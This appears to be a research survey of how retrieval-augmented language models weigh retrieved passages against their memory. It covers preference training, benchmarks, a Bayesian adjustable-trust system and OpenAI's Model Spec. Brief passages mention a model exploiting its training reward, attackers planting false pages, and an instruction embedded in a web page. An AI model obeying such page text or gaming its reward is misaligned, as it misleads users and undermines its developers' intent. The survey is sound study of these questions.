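Biden is the "better" answer in the last row only because the model remembers it. The researchers first gave the models supervised training on the same kinds of example, then trained them with DPO. They measured separately how often the models followed a document containing an answer and how often the models kept their remembered answer when every document was irrelevant.

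| Model and training | Followed the document | Ignored irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 7B, untrained | 43.5% | 9.8% |
| Supervised only | 71.1% | 36.5% |
| Supervised and DPO | 80.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, untrained | 52.7% | 12.0% |
| Supervised only | 76.0% | 42.9% |
| Supervised and DPO | 76.1% | 44.6% |

Both skills improved together, which is the best evidence in this section that training doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. Most of the improvement came from supervised training, and DPO added almost nothing for Llama 2. Even after both stages, irrelevant documents misled the models more than half the time.

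The first column doesn't measure accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues altered some of the documents to give false answers and trained the model to always prefer the document's answer when there is one. KnowPO therefore teaches a model to judge whether a document is relevant, and the model should still follow a relevant but false document over its own memory.

The balance also depends on the mix of preference pairs. The researchers varied the ratio of pairs that discourage ignoring the passage to pairs that discourage using irrelevant passages, from 1:5 to 5:1. Increasing the share of the first kind made Baichuan2 follow documents more often but also made it easier to distract. They settled on equal numbers of each.

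The trained models also did better on 4,000 medical questions, but the skill of following documents carried over better than the skill of ignoring irrelevant ones. Baichuan2 followed documents 96.2% of the time, up from 58.7%, but ignored irrelevant ones only 24.1% of the time, up from 10.7%. The medical documents were easier to use than the general ones, which probably explains why Baichuan2 followed them so often. Its low rate of ignoring irrelevant documents suggests that developers should recheck the balance between the two skills in each new field.

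#### Answering and abstaining

A similar trade-off occurs when a model is supposed to abstain if the passages lack an answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* tested 39 models on the same questions with and without the key information in the passage. Most were more likely to answer when they should have abstained than to abstain when they should have answered. Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions when the passage lacked the information and declined 7.7% when the passage had it.

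Reasoning before answering raised the rate of unsupported answers from 27.9% to 56.6% for Qwen3.6 27B but lowered it from 32.1% to 17.3% for Qwen3.5 9B. Some of these answers would be correct ones from memory, but the benchmark counts them as errors because it requires models to use only the passage.

The researchers then trained models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Adding answerable examples led to more unsupported answers, and adding unanswerable ones led to more unnecessary refusals. So the mix of training examples matters for reinforcement learning as well as for DPO.

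### Adding a judgement of the passage

RPO, short for retrieval preference optimization, tries to build a judgement of the passage into the training itself. It uses pairs from questions where the model was right either with the retrieved passages or without them, but not both. It then adds a term to the expression inside DPO's $\sigma$:

$$\pm \frac{\beta}{|D|} \log \frac{p(D \mid x)}{p_0(D \mid x)}$$

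Here $x$ is the question alone, $D$ is the retrieved text and $|D|$ is its length. The sign is positive when the passage-based answer was right and negative when the answer from memory was right. Training therefore raises the probability of helpful passages given the question and lowers that of misleading ones. Yan and colleagues treat this probability as an implicit measure of the passage's relevance.

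It isn't obvious why this should change the answer. The loss depends on the sum of the terms, so it can fall when a misleading passage becomes less likely, even if the model still copies from it. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully stop the model from exploiting the reward. The case for the extra term is therefore mostly empirical.

Llama 2 7B was trained on Natural Questions only and tested on four datasets. The last column shows results from a separate test on PopQA in which all the retrieved information was wrong.

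| Training | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | RGB | PopQA, wrong passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 48.8% | 52.5% | 91.6% | 18.6% |
| Supervised | 36.0% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 94.6% | 19.5% |
| Supervised and DPO | 43.5% | 53.6% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 19.3% |
| Supervised and RPO | 45.3% | 55.8% | 57.6% | 97.3% | 23.5% |

DPO's training pairs covered both kinds of conflict, but DPO did no better than supervised training when the passages were wrong. RPO gained about four points over both, a real but small improvement, and the RPO model still answered more than three-quarters of these questions incorrectly. It would have missed some of them even without the wrong passages, so estimating how many correct memories it lost would require its closed-book accuracy.

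The gains on the other three datasets show that the training transfers to new questions. They were much smaller than the 23-point gain on Natural Questions, so part of that gain probably came from learning the dataset's style.

RPO adds no extra steps when the model answers, whereas Self-RAG needs 2 to 11 model calls by Yan and colleagues' count. Self-RAG did better on TriviaQA with Llama 2 (68.9% against 57.6%). With Llama 3 8B, RPO led by 3 to 10 points on all three datasets where Yan and colleagues list a Self-RAG score, but the Self-RAG scores come from an earlier paper.

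### Recent work on small models

In *RIMS* (July 2026), Tian, Dong and colleagues present a method for models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. These models store less knowledge, so they need retrieval more, but irrelevant passages also distract them more easily.

RIMS gives the model a question, the retrieved documents and the correct answer, and has it write reasoning that leads to the answer. It keeps the responses that end in the right answer as the preferred ones. The rejected responses are those the model writes without seeing the answer, as in ordinary use. Some of these may also be correct, since the procedure apparently doesn't filter out correct responses.

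Repeating this gives several preferred and several rejected responses per question. An earlier method, RoseRAG, trains on only the hardest pair, made up of the least likely preferred response and the most likely rejected one. RIMS combines all of them using a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\text{LSE}_\tau(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{1}{\tau} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\tau x_i}$$

For the rejected responses, each $x_i$ is the logarithm of a response's probability. With values of −2 and −5 and $\tau = 1$, the result is about −1.95, close to the larger value, and the more likely response gets about 95% of the weight in training. For the preferred responses, the method reverses the signs so that the least likely response gets the most weight. These weights change as the model learns, whereas RoseRAG chooses its pair once at the start.

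These are exact-match scores on four sets of multi-step questions, with 500 questions from each:

| Test | Qwen2.5 1.5B: plain RAG | RoseRAG | RIMS | Gemma 2 2B: plain RAG | RoseRAG | RIMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.0% | 36.6% | 39.0% | 39.2% | 41.4% | 42.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 15.2% | 29.6% | 32.2% | 19.4% | 32.4% | 35.8% |
| MultiHop-RAG | 7.4% | 45.4% | 52.6% | 15.6% | 58.2% | 59.0% |
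| MuSiQue | 7.6% | 9.4% | 10.8% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 12.4% |

RIMS clearly beats plain RAG, but its lead over RoseRAG is mostly small. Apart from a 7-point gain on MultiHop-RAG, the differences are at most 17 questions out of 500. The very large gains over plain RAG on MultiHop-RAG may partly come from learning the dataset's answer format, because the training questions came from the same dataset.

Using more responses per question did not reliably help either. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell as the number of responses grew, which weakens the argument that RoseRAG loses useful information by choosing only one pair.

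RIMS seems to make models less sensitive to extra documents. Plain RAG's accuracy on HotpotQA declined with more than five documents, while RIMS's held steady. But the main results pool questions that had good search results with questions that had bad ones, so they don't show whether RIMS improved the model's use of good passages, its resistance to bad ones, or both.

### Side effects

Training a model to copy false passages could damage its memory. To check for this, Bi and colleagues tested Context-DPO models without passages on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy on choosing the single best answer changed by −2.0 to +0.6 points. They conclude that following the passage and knowing the facts are separate, and recommend this training as standard practice. The test supports only the narrower claim that the models kept most of their knowledge,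 and doesn't show that they would use it when a passage contradicts it.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether KnowPO's models had memorized the conflicting answers in their training data. When asked without any documents, the models gave those answers 4–5% of the time, which the researchers consider negligible. However, the researchers had chosen conflicting answers that differed from each model's original answers, so even a few percent suggests that some answers changed. Some of the changes may have been corrections, since not all the conflicting answers were false.

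Tian and colleagues also found that RIMS did about as well as the original model when it had no documents. These checks all use factual questions, so they can't rule out losses in skills such as coding or long conversations.

### Who decides which answer is better?

The methods above mostly use answer keys to label their pairs. Many real requests have no single correct answer, so developers of general chatbots also rely on people's ratings, often through a reward model, which scores responses in place of a person. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that repeat a false passage, training on those scores will increase over-reliance on retrieved passages.

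*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models and general language models on 1,485 pairs of responses, where guessing would get 50% right. The "conflict" pairs involve false documents that GPT-4o wrote, and the better response is the factually correct one.

| Model doing the judging | Overall | Citations | Abstention | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 78.3% | 68.1% | 74.2% | 83.2% |
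| INF-ORM 70B | 76.6% | 62.9% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron Reward 70B | 70.8% | 58.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 64.4% | 72.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.5% | 61.5% | 51.8% | 57.6% |
| InternLM2 Reward 1.8B | 57.1% | 54.6% | 62.7% | 41.3% |

The best judge models of 2024 usually preferred the truthful response but did worse on citations. The smallest judge in the table more often preferred the response misled by false documents, so training with it could worsen a model's over-reliance on retrieved documents.

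Some of the errors may be in the labels. Four commercial models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, scored the responses, and their average scores determined which response in each pair was labeled better. When GPT-4o mini compared the two responses in each pair directly, it agreed with those labels only 59.5% of the time. But the labels matched a human annotator's fairly well on a sample of 300 pairs, with a correlation of 0.84.

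Jin and colleagues also checked whether models trained for retrieval gave the better response a higher probability than the misled one. On the conflict pairs, the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG did so 41.8% of the time, and two models trained with Yoran and colleagues' method did so 42–43% of the time. All three models gave the misled response the higher probability more often, although these probabilities also depend on the responses' length and wording.

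#### Could a taste for citations reward over-reliance?

People who rate answers may prefer those that sound confident and cite a source. Suppose a search returns a page that wrongly puts Vienna on the Loire. Asked which river runs through the city, one model answers "the Loire" and links to the page, while another answers "the Danube" and explains that it disagrees with the page. A rater who doesn't know the answer and follows the link will find that the page supports the first model. Confidence could also lead raters to favor wrong answers, since GPT-4o's wrong answers in Yigit-Sert's tests were more assertive when the passages were false.

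This is plausible, but none of the studies in this section tests it. Jin and colleagues come closest, but their conflict pairs don't separate the effect of a citation or a confident tone from the effect of the answer itself, and their judges are models instead of people. A direct test would give raters questions with false passages and no answer key, vary the citations and the tone separately, and train a model on the raters' choices to see whether it copies more false claims.

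KnowPO provides evidence that an incidental feature of the preferred answers, their length, can change which source a model relies on. In the original pairs, answers from memory tended to be longer than answers from documents, and DPO taught the models to prefer longer answers. Baichuan2 followed documents 54.5% of the time after training on these pairs, compared with 80.6% when the researchers rewrote the answers to similar lengths.

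## Can one fixed rule be right for every use?

One fixed rule probably can't be right for every use with current methods. How far a model should trust a passage depends on how often the passages in that system are right, which can't be determined from a single question and passage. A company's reviewed manuals deserve more trust than the open web. In October 2026, Pham and Tran turned this idea into a mathematical argument, tested it on 13 methods, and built a system with an adjustable level of trust.

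### Fixed rules and straight lines

Their score is the percentage of questions a system answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so abstaining counts as zero. Let $\pi$ be the share of passages that are right, among those that give an answer at all. A fixed rule is any method that ignores $\pi$, however cleverly it reads the passage. If it scores $S_1$ on right passages and $S_0$ on wrong ones, its overall score is

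$$S(\pi) = \pi S_1 + (1 - \pi) S_0$$

This is a straight line when plotted against $\pi$. For example, a rule that follows the passage might score +70 on right passages and −65 on wrong ones. A model that answers closed-book might score −1 whatever the passages contain, because it is right about as often as it is wrong. The two rules tie when $70\pi - 65(1 - \pi) = -1$, which gives $\pi = 64/135$, so following the passage is better only if more than about 47% of passages are right.

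| Passages that are right | Follow the passage | Answer closed-book | Best choice for someone who knows $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −51.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | +2.5 | −1 | +2.5 |
| 90% | +56.5 | −1 | +56.5 |

Someone who knew $\pi$ could switch rules at 47%. Their score would stay at −1 up to that point and then rise. With more rules to choose from, the score would bend at more points and approach a smooth curve. The curve is convex (it bends upwards) because it follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each rule. A fixed rule can therefore touch the curve but never rise above it.

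This proof shows only that knowing $\pi$ can't hurt and that a rule loses points wherever it isn't the best choice. It doesn't rule out a fixed rule that is the best choice everywhere. For example, a model that could always tell which source was right would also score along a straight line, and knowing $\pi$ would not improve it. How much knowing $\pi$ helps in practice therefore depends on how well models can judge individual passages.

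### What a disagreement reveals

When the passage and the model's memory give different answers, at most one is right. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{passage right} \mid E]}{\Pr[\text{memory right} \mid E]} = \frac{\Pr[\text{passage right}]}{\Pr[\text{memory right}]} \times \frac{\Pr[E \mid \text{passage right}]}{\Pr[E \mid \text{memory right}]}$$

Here $E$ is everything the system can observe about this case. The first ratio on the right is the prior, which depends on where the system gets its passages, and the second ratio is the evidence.

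Suppose the evidence favors memory by two to one. In a system where the passage is right three times as often as memory when they conflict, the odds for the passage are 3 × 1/2, or 1.5 to 1. In a system where memory is right three times as often, the odds for the passage are 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or 6 to 1 for memory. The model should therefore answer the same question differently in the two systems, even with the same passage. Strong evidence would outweigh either prior, so $\pi$ matters most when the model can't easily judge the passage.

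The size of the disagreement between a passage and a model's memory is poor evidence of which is right. In one invented case, a false passage leads a model to give "Loire" a probability of 0.9 and "Danube" 0.1 for the river in Vienna, while without the passage the probabilities are reversed. In another, the passage is true and the model misremembers, so "Danube" gets 0.9 with the passage and 0.1 without it. AdaCAD uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to set how strongly it amplifies the passage, and this divergence is the same in both cases (about 0.37 with the natural logarithms in AdaCAD's released code). AdaCAD would therefore amplify the passage equally in both cases, favouring the wrong answer in the first and the right one in the second.

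Despite this symmetry, divergence could still be useful in practice, because the two mirror-image cases may not be equally common. Pham and Tran's proof assumes that, among conflicts, divergence is unrelated to which source is right, and that assumption needs to be tested with data.

### Testing the rules on GRACE

To get the data, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that changes what the model reads while keeping the question the same. The context is a list of facts from Wikidata instead of a prose passage. Each question comes in four versions:

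| Context | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Right | the original facts |
| Missing | one fact on the path to the answer removed |
| Wrong | the facts on that path replaced by copies that lead to a wrong answer |
| Competing | the right facts and the wrong copies together |

The model's closed-book answer is the same in all four versions of a question, so any difference in score comes from the context. The main comparison used 675 questions, or 2,700 cases. All 13 methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, and nine of them also ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with written reasoning turned off.

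The table shows some of the scores. The plain reader gets the context and a prompt that allows it to use its own knowledge. GenRead doesn't use the context and instead has the model write a background passage. USC (universal self-consistency) samples several answers and has the model choose the most consistent one.

| Model and method | Right | Missing | Wrong | Competing | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
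| Qwen: plain reader | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| Qwen: USC | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen: Astute RAG | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen: GenRead | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen: Pham and Tran's system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama: plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama: CAD | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama: AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
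| Llama: CK-PLUG | 53.3 | 19.0 | −41.3 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Llama: TCR | 56.7 | 24.7 | −41.5 | 27.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama: Pham and Tran's system | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 | 35.0 |

No existing method did well on both right and wrong contexts. Methods that followed the context did much worse when it was wrong, and those that relied on memory missed much of the benefit when it was right. CAD, AdaCAD, CK-PLUG and TCR, which adjust how much a model relies on the context, all scored lower overall than the plain reader.

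The overall scores depend on GRACE's mix of contexts, only a quarter of which are simply right. AdaCAD had the best score of any Llama method on right contexts. Based on the table, its line crosses the plain reader's at $\pi \approx 0.79$, so it would beat the plain reader in a system where more than about 79% of contexts are right and the rest are wrong. Many systems with good search probably meet that condition.

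The cost of using AdaCAD below that point is easiest to see in the 267 questions that Llama answered correctly closed-book and then read with a wrong context:

| Method | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |
| Pham and Tran's system | 16.5% | 51.3% | 32.2% |

AdaCAD mostly turned abstentions into wrong answers. With the right context for the same questions, it was correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the plain reader.

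Its weight was also nearly the same whether the model's memory was right or wrong. On that scale, the weight can range from 0 to about 0.69. Among wrong contexts, it averaged 0.345 when Llama's closed-book answer was right and 0.343 when that answer was wrong. For Qwen, the average was 0.169 in both cases.

This supports the assumption behind the proof but doesn't fully test it. The comparison uses only wrong contexts and varies whether memory is right. A fuller test would compare conflicts where the context is right with conflicts where memory is right. The weight was somewhat higher with wrong contexts (0.335) than with right ones (0.284), but right contexts often agree with memory, which by itself lowers the divergence. Still, a weight that rises when the context is wrong should reduce a system's reliance on the context, and AdaCAD uses it to increase that reliance.

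Some of GRACE's errors are also implausible. The software that made the 675 wrong contexts used "George Washington" as a default wrong answer in 101 of them, including one that names him as a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Models reject absurd errors more easily than plausible ones, but leaving those cases out hardly changed the overall results.

### Writing down what the model knows

Pham and Tran's own system tries to supply both parts of the Bayes calculation, evidence about the model's memory and a stated value of $\pi$. It works in four steps:

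1. The model sees the question and the context, and writes short notes of what it knows. A note can confirm a fact in the context, contradict it, add another fact or link the question to the answer. The model does this six times, and the system counts how often each note recurs.
2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true, and attaches a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I believe".
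3. The model reads the context and the notes together. It reports what the context supports, what its own knowledge supports, whether the two conflict, and its conclusion.
4. A trained classifier, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct and adjusts it for $\pi$. The system gives the best answer if its probability is above one half, and otherwise abstains.

Removing the notes reduced overall scores the most, by 21.7 points for Qwen and 14.4 for Llama. When Qwen could answer a question closed-book but was given a wrong context, the plain reader answered correctly only 8.2% of the time, although its prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. With the notes, the figure was 67.0%. The model has access to the context while it writes the notes, so they aren't an independent record of its memory.

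The confidence phrases also mattered. When the system labeled every note "I am confident", Llama's score on wrong contexts fell from −4.1 to −32.7.

The phrases don't correspond directly to probabilities, though. If $p$ is the estimated probability that a note is true, the system expresses a confidence $c$ given by

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{U}{\lambda}$$

where $U$ is the reward for a true note and $\lambda$ is the cost of a false one. For notes that would help answer the question, $U/\lambda$ is 2. A useful note with a two-thirds chance of being true has odds of 2 to 1, which the formula doubles to 4 to 1. That is a confidence of 0.8, enough for "I am confident". The system deliberately overstates useful knowledge, and a user shouldn't read the phrase as a calibrated estimate.

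#### Changing the level of trust

The researchers trained the selector on data they describe as having one right context in four, so its starting value is $\pi_0 = 0.25$. For a system with a different share, it adjusts the odds of every answer that comes from the context:

$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{P}{1-P} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Suppose the selector gives a context's answer a probability of 0.5 at $\pi_0 = 0.25$, and the user states that 75% of contexts are right. The prior odds rise from 1/3 to 3, a factor of 9, so the answer's odds rise from 1 to 9 and its probability becomes 0.9. An answer that started at 0.1 would rise to 0.5, which is still slightly too low for the system to give that answer.

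This adjustment is exact only if the selector's probabilities are well calibrated and the new system differs from the training data only in $\pi$. It also leaves the probabilities of answers from memory unchanged. In the example, if memory's conflicting answer had a probability of 0.4, it would stay at 0.4 while the context's answer rose to 0.9, even though the two can't both be correct. The paper acknowledges that this favors memory when $\pi$ is high.

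The starting value may also be off. One of the four GRACE versions is a right context, which gives 0.25, but the paper defines $\pi$ as a share of only the contexts that give an answer. Contexts with a missing fact often give no answer, and competing contexts often lead to the right answer. The true starting share was therefore probably above 0.25, which would make the upward adjustments too large.

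On GRACE, the system still beat the best fixed method by a wide margin when many contexts were wrong. The next table shows its lead over whichever competitor did best on each mix of right and wrong contexts, with $\pi$ set to the true share.

| Contexts that are right | Lead with Qwen | Lead with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7 | 10.7 |
| 25% | 25.8 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 21.3 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 11.4 | 4.1 (not significant) |
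| 99% | 1.5 (not significant) | 0.7 (not significant) |

The system gains least where search works well. It also had an advantage over most competitors because its trained parts learned from other GRACE questions with the same kinds of error.

### Where the adjustable system fails

ClashEval, the 2024 benchmark with planted errors, was a fairer test because Pham and Tran fixed their system and recorded their predictions before running the test. With Llama, their system beat CK-PLUG by 12.2 points, AdaCAD by 21.3 and TCR by 25.6. But it still scored −29.1, which means it gave far more wrong answers than right ones. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0. GenRead scored −9.5, largely because it abstained on 62% of questions.

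The main problem was poor calibration. The selector was trained on lists of facts, and on ClashEval's passages it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time. The test also used $\pi = 0.25$, although only about 11% of the documents were unaltered. With Qwen, the system tied with Astute RAG and beat the other ten methods.

An earlier version had failed for a similar reason on Mintaka, a set of more varied questions. Qwen's own conclusions scored 44.2 before selection, but the selector's choices scored only 26.4. The selector had learned that the name in a note is often the answer, so when asked about an author who had piloted steamboats, it chose "Mississippi River". The researchers later changed the selector's candidates and training, but a developer with a new kind of question may have to retrain it.

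The approach also can't help where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, the models' closed-book answers were wrong 60% of the time. Qwen scored 2.0 with the system and 11.4 as a plain reader. Raising $\pi$ to 0.99 brought the system's score up to 8.8, as expected when the model has little useful memory to weigh against the passages.

#### Who knows the value of π?

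A developer can estimate $\pi$ by checking a sample of passages by hand. If 90 of 100 are right, the true share is probably between 83% and 94%. The adjustment uses the odds, which are more than three times as high at the top of that range as at the bottom. Small errors may not matter much, since the overall score on GRACE's standard mix barely changed between $\pi = 0.1$ and $\pi = 0.5$. But a large error matters a great deal. With $\pi = 0.99$, the Qwen system scored −63.7 on wrong contexts, the same as a plain reader.

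A more serious difficulty is that $\pi$ varies within a system. A search engine may return accurate pages for nearly every question about capital cities and mostly false ones about an invented hot-dog-eating championship. Using one value for the whole system still applies a fixed rule across topics. Attackers can also change the share of false pages for one question without affecting the average. Separate values for different topics or kinds of source would probably work better, but each would need its own sample, and Pham and Tran tested only one value for each mix.

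### Letting the user decide

Reliability isn't the only consideration, because some people want to know what a document states, whether or not it is true. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested whether models could follow three kinds of instruction. If a model remembers that the Danube flows through Vienna, its answers should be:

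| Instruction | Passage agrees | Passage names the Loire | Passage is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passage | Danube | Loire | "I don't know" |
| Use the passage first, then memory | Danube | Loire | Danube |
| Use memory first, then the passage if unsure | Danube | Danube | Danube |

They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on three sets of questions, with as many as 1,000 irrelevant passages in the prompt. No model got more than 50% of questions right overall, but a question counts as right only if the model gives the expected answer in all nine cells of the table. A model that was right 93% of the time in each cell, with unrelated errors across cells, would score only about 52%. The larger models did much better than the smaller ones, by up to 37.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 36.3 for Llama 3.1.

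The same instruction also affected the two families differently. When the passage conflicted with the model's memory, telling the model to use only the passage raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by nearly 20 points compared with the other two instructions, but lowered Llama 3.1's by up to 10.2 points. A developer who offers users a choice of modes should therefore test each mode on the model in use. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

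#### A fixed order of priority

*Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single order of priority for all uses, in which the user's instructions come first, then the retrieved passages, then the model's memory. Instructions include assumptions the user asks the model to make. If a user writes, "Suppose the Loire flowed through Vienna. Where would the city's river meet the sea?", the model should answer the Atlantic, even if a passage correctly says that Vienna's river, the Danube, flows into the Black Sea.

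A model can learn this order from a few thousand training examples written by GPT-4o. Training on them raised a 7-billion-parameter model's F1 from 28.5 to 89.4 on questions where the user's assumptions changed some of the facts. GPT-4o scored 86.5 on the same questions.

Putting instructions first is easy to defend when the user is openly asking about a hypothetical, but riskier when the user is mistaken. Someone who asks which bridges cross the Loire in Vienna hasn't asked the model to pretend. Chatbots already accept many false premises of this kind, as Suzgun and colleagues found with news questions. Training on hypothetical questions could make this worse if the model doesn't learn to tell hypotheticals from mistakes.

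Putting passages above memory means assuming a high $\pi$. In a footnote, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memory could be more reliable when the retrieved text is flawed, but they assume that passages are generally helpful, since otherwise there would be no need for RAG. That assumption justifies using retrieval but not always following it, because passages can be helpful on average and still be wrong in cases where memory is right. In Astute RAG's tests with ordinary Google results, for example, memory was right in nearly half of the conflicts.

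### What AI companies publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers retrieved text mainly as a possible source of instructions. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions and default guidelines. Quoted text and tool outputs, such as a retrieved web page, have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it.

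An earlier version made the same distinction. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes its rule that models must treat instructions in such content "as information rather than instructions". Under this rule, a model should not obey a line on a web page such as "recommend this hotel to every visitor". The rule does not address whether the model should believe the page's statement that the hotel has a pool.

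OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which is more relevant to belief, describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user or developer can override only with an explicit instruction. A model that followed this would presumably not repeat a page it had good reason to think false, unless someone had asked for an answer from that page alone. This resembles the choice between "strict" and "truth" modes described earlier, with truth as the default. It doesn't settle how much evidence against a page is enough to reject it, which depends on $\pi$.

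The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. That subsection concerns the user's intentions more than the reliability of web pages. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

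According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules of action. Neither approach removes the need to estimate how reliable a page is. A published standard is also not evidence of how models behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

The decision should probably be divided among the developer, the user and the model. A developer can measure how often the search returns false pages, which a user usually can't. The user knows whether they want the document's answer or the true one, and how serious a mistake would be. The model is the only part of the system that reads every passage, so it has to judge the evidence in each case. A developer could therefore set $\pi$ for each collection, let users choose between modes, and raise the threshold for answering when errors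 would be serious.

### One answer or both?

A system can avoid part of the problem by reporting which answer each source supports. For a question about Vienna's river, it could reply that the answer is the Loire according to the retrieved page but the Danube according to the model's memory, so that the user can check.

Pham and Tran compared how often their system's full answers and the plain reader's short answers would warn a user. They counted a wrong answer as unwarned if the system didn't report a conflict.

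| Measure | Qwen, right context | Qwen, wrong context | Llama, right context | Llama, wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a conflict | 12.7% | 76.9% | 14.2% | 45.6% |
| Wrong and unwarned, plain reader | 6.4% | 69.2% | 7.4% | 26.4% |
| Wrong and unwarned, full answer | 6.4% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| Right answer appears, plain reader | 78.5% | 3.4% | 79.3% | 9.6% |
| Right answer appears, full answer | 91.7% | 63.6% | 90.5% | 42.7% |

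These differences are large, but the comparison is biased toward the full answers. The plain reader could give only a short answer, so it could not warn of a conflict, and an answer that names two candidates is more likely to include the right one. A better comparison would use a plain reader instructed to mention conflicts.

$\pi$ also matters when the model reports both sources. If 95% of contexts are right, Qwen's rates imply about 12 warnings about right contexts and four about wrong ones per 100 questions. Three in four warnings would be false, and users might learn to ignore them. If half the contexts were wrong, about six in seven warnings would be justified.

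Qwen's wording helps somewhat in judging whether it is right. When it wrote that it was confident in what it knew, that part of its answer was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% when it wrote "I believe" or similar and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or similar. However, it used none of these phrases in two-thirds of its answers.

An agent that books a train or changes a database has to act on one value, or stop and ask. When a person reads the answer, showing both sources is probably the better default if they conflict and the stakes justify a check. Pham and Tran counted only what the answers contained, so it would take a study with real users to find out whether people notice the warnings and make better decisions because of them.
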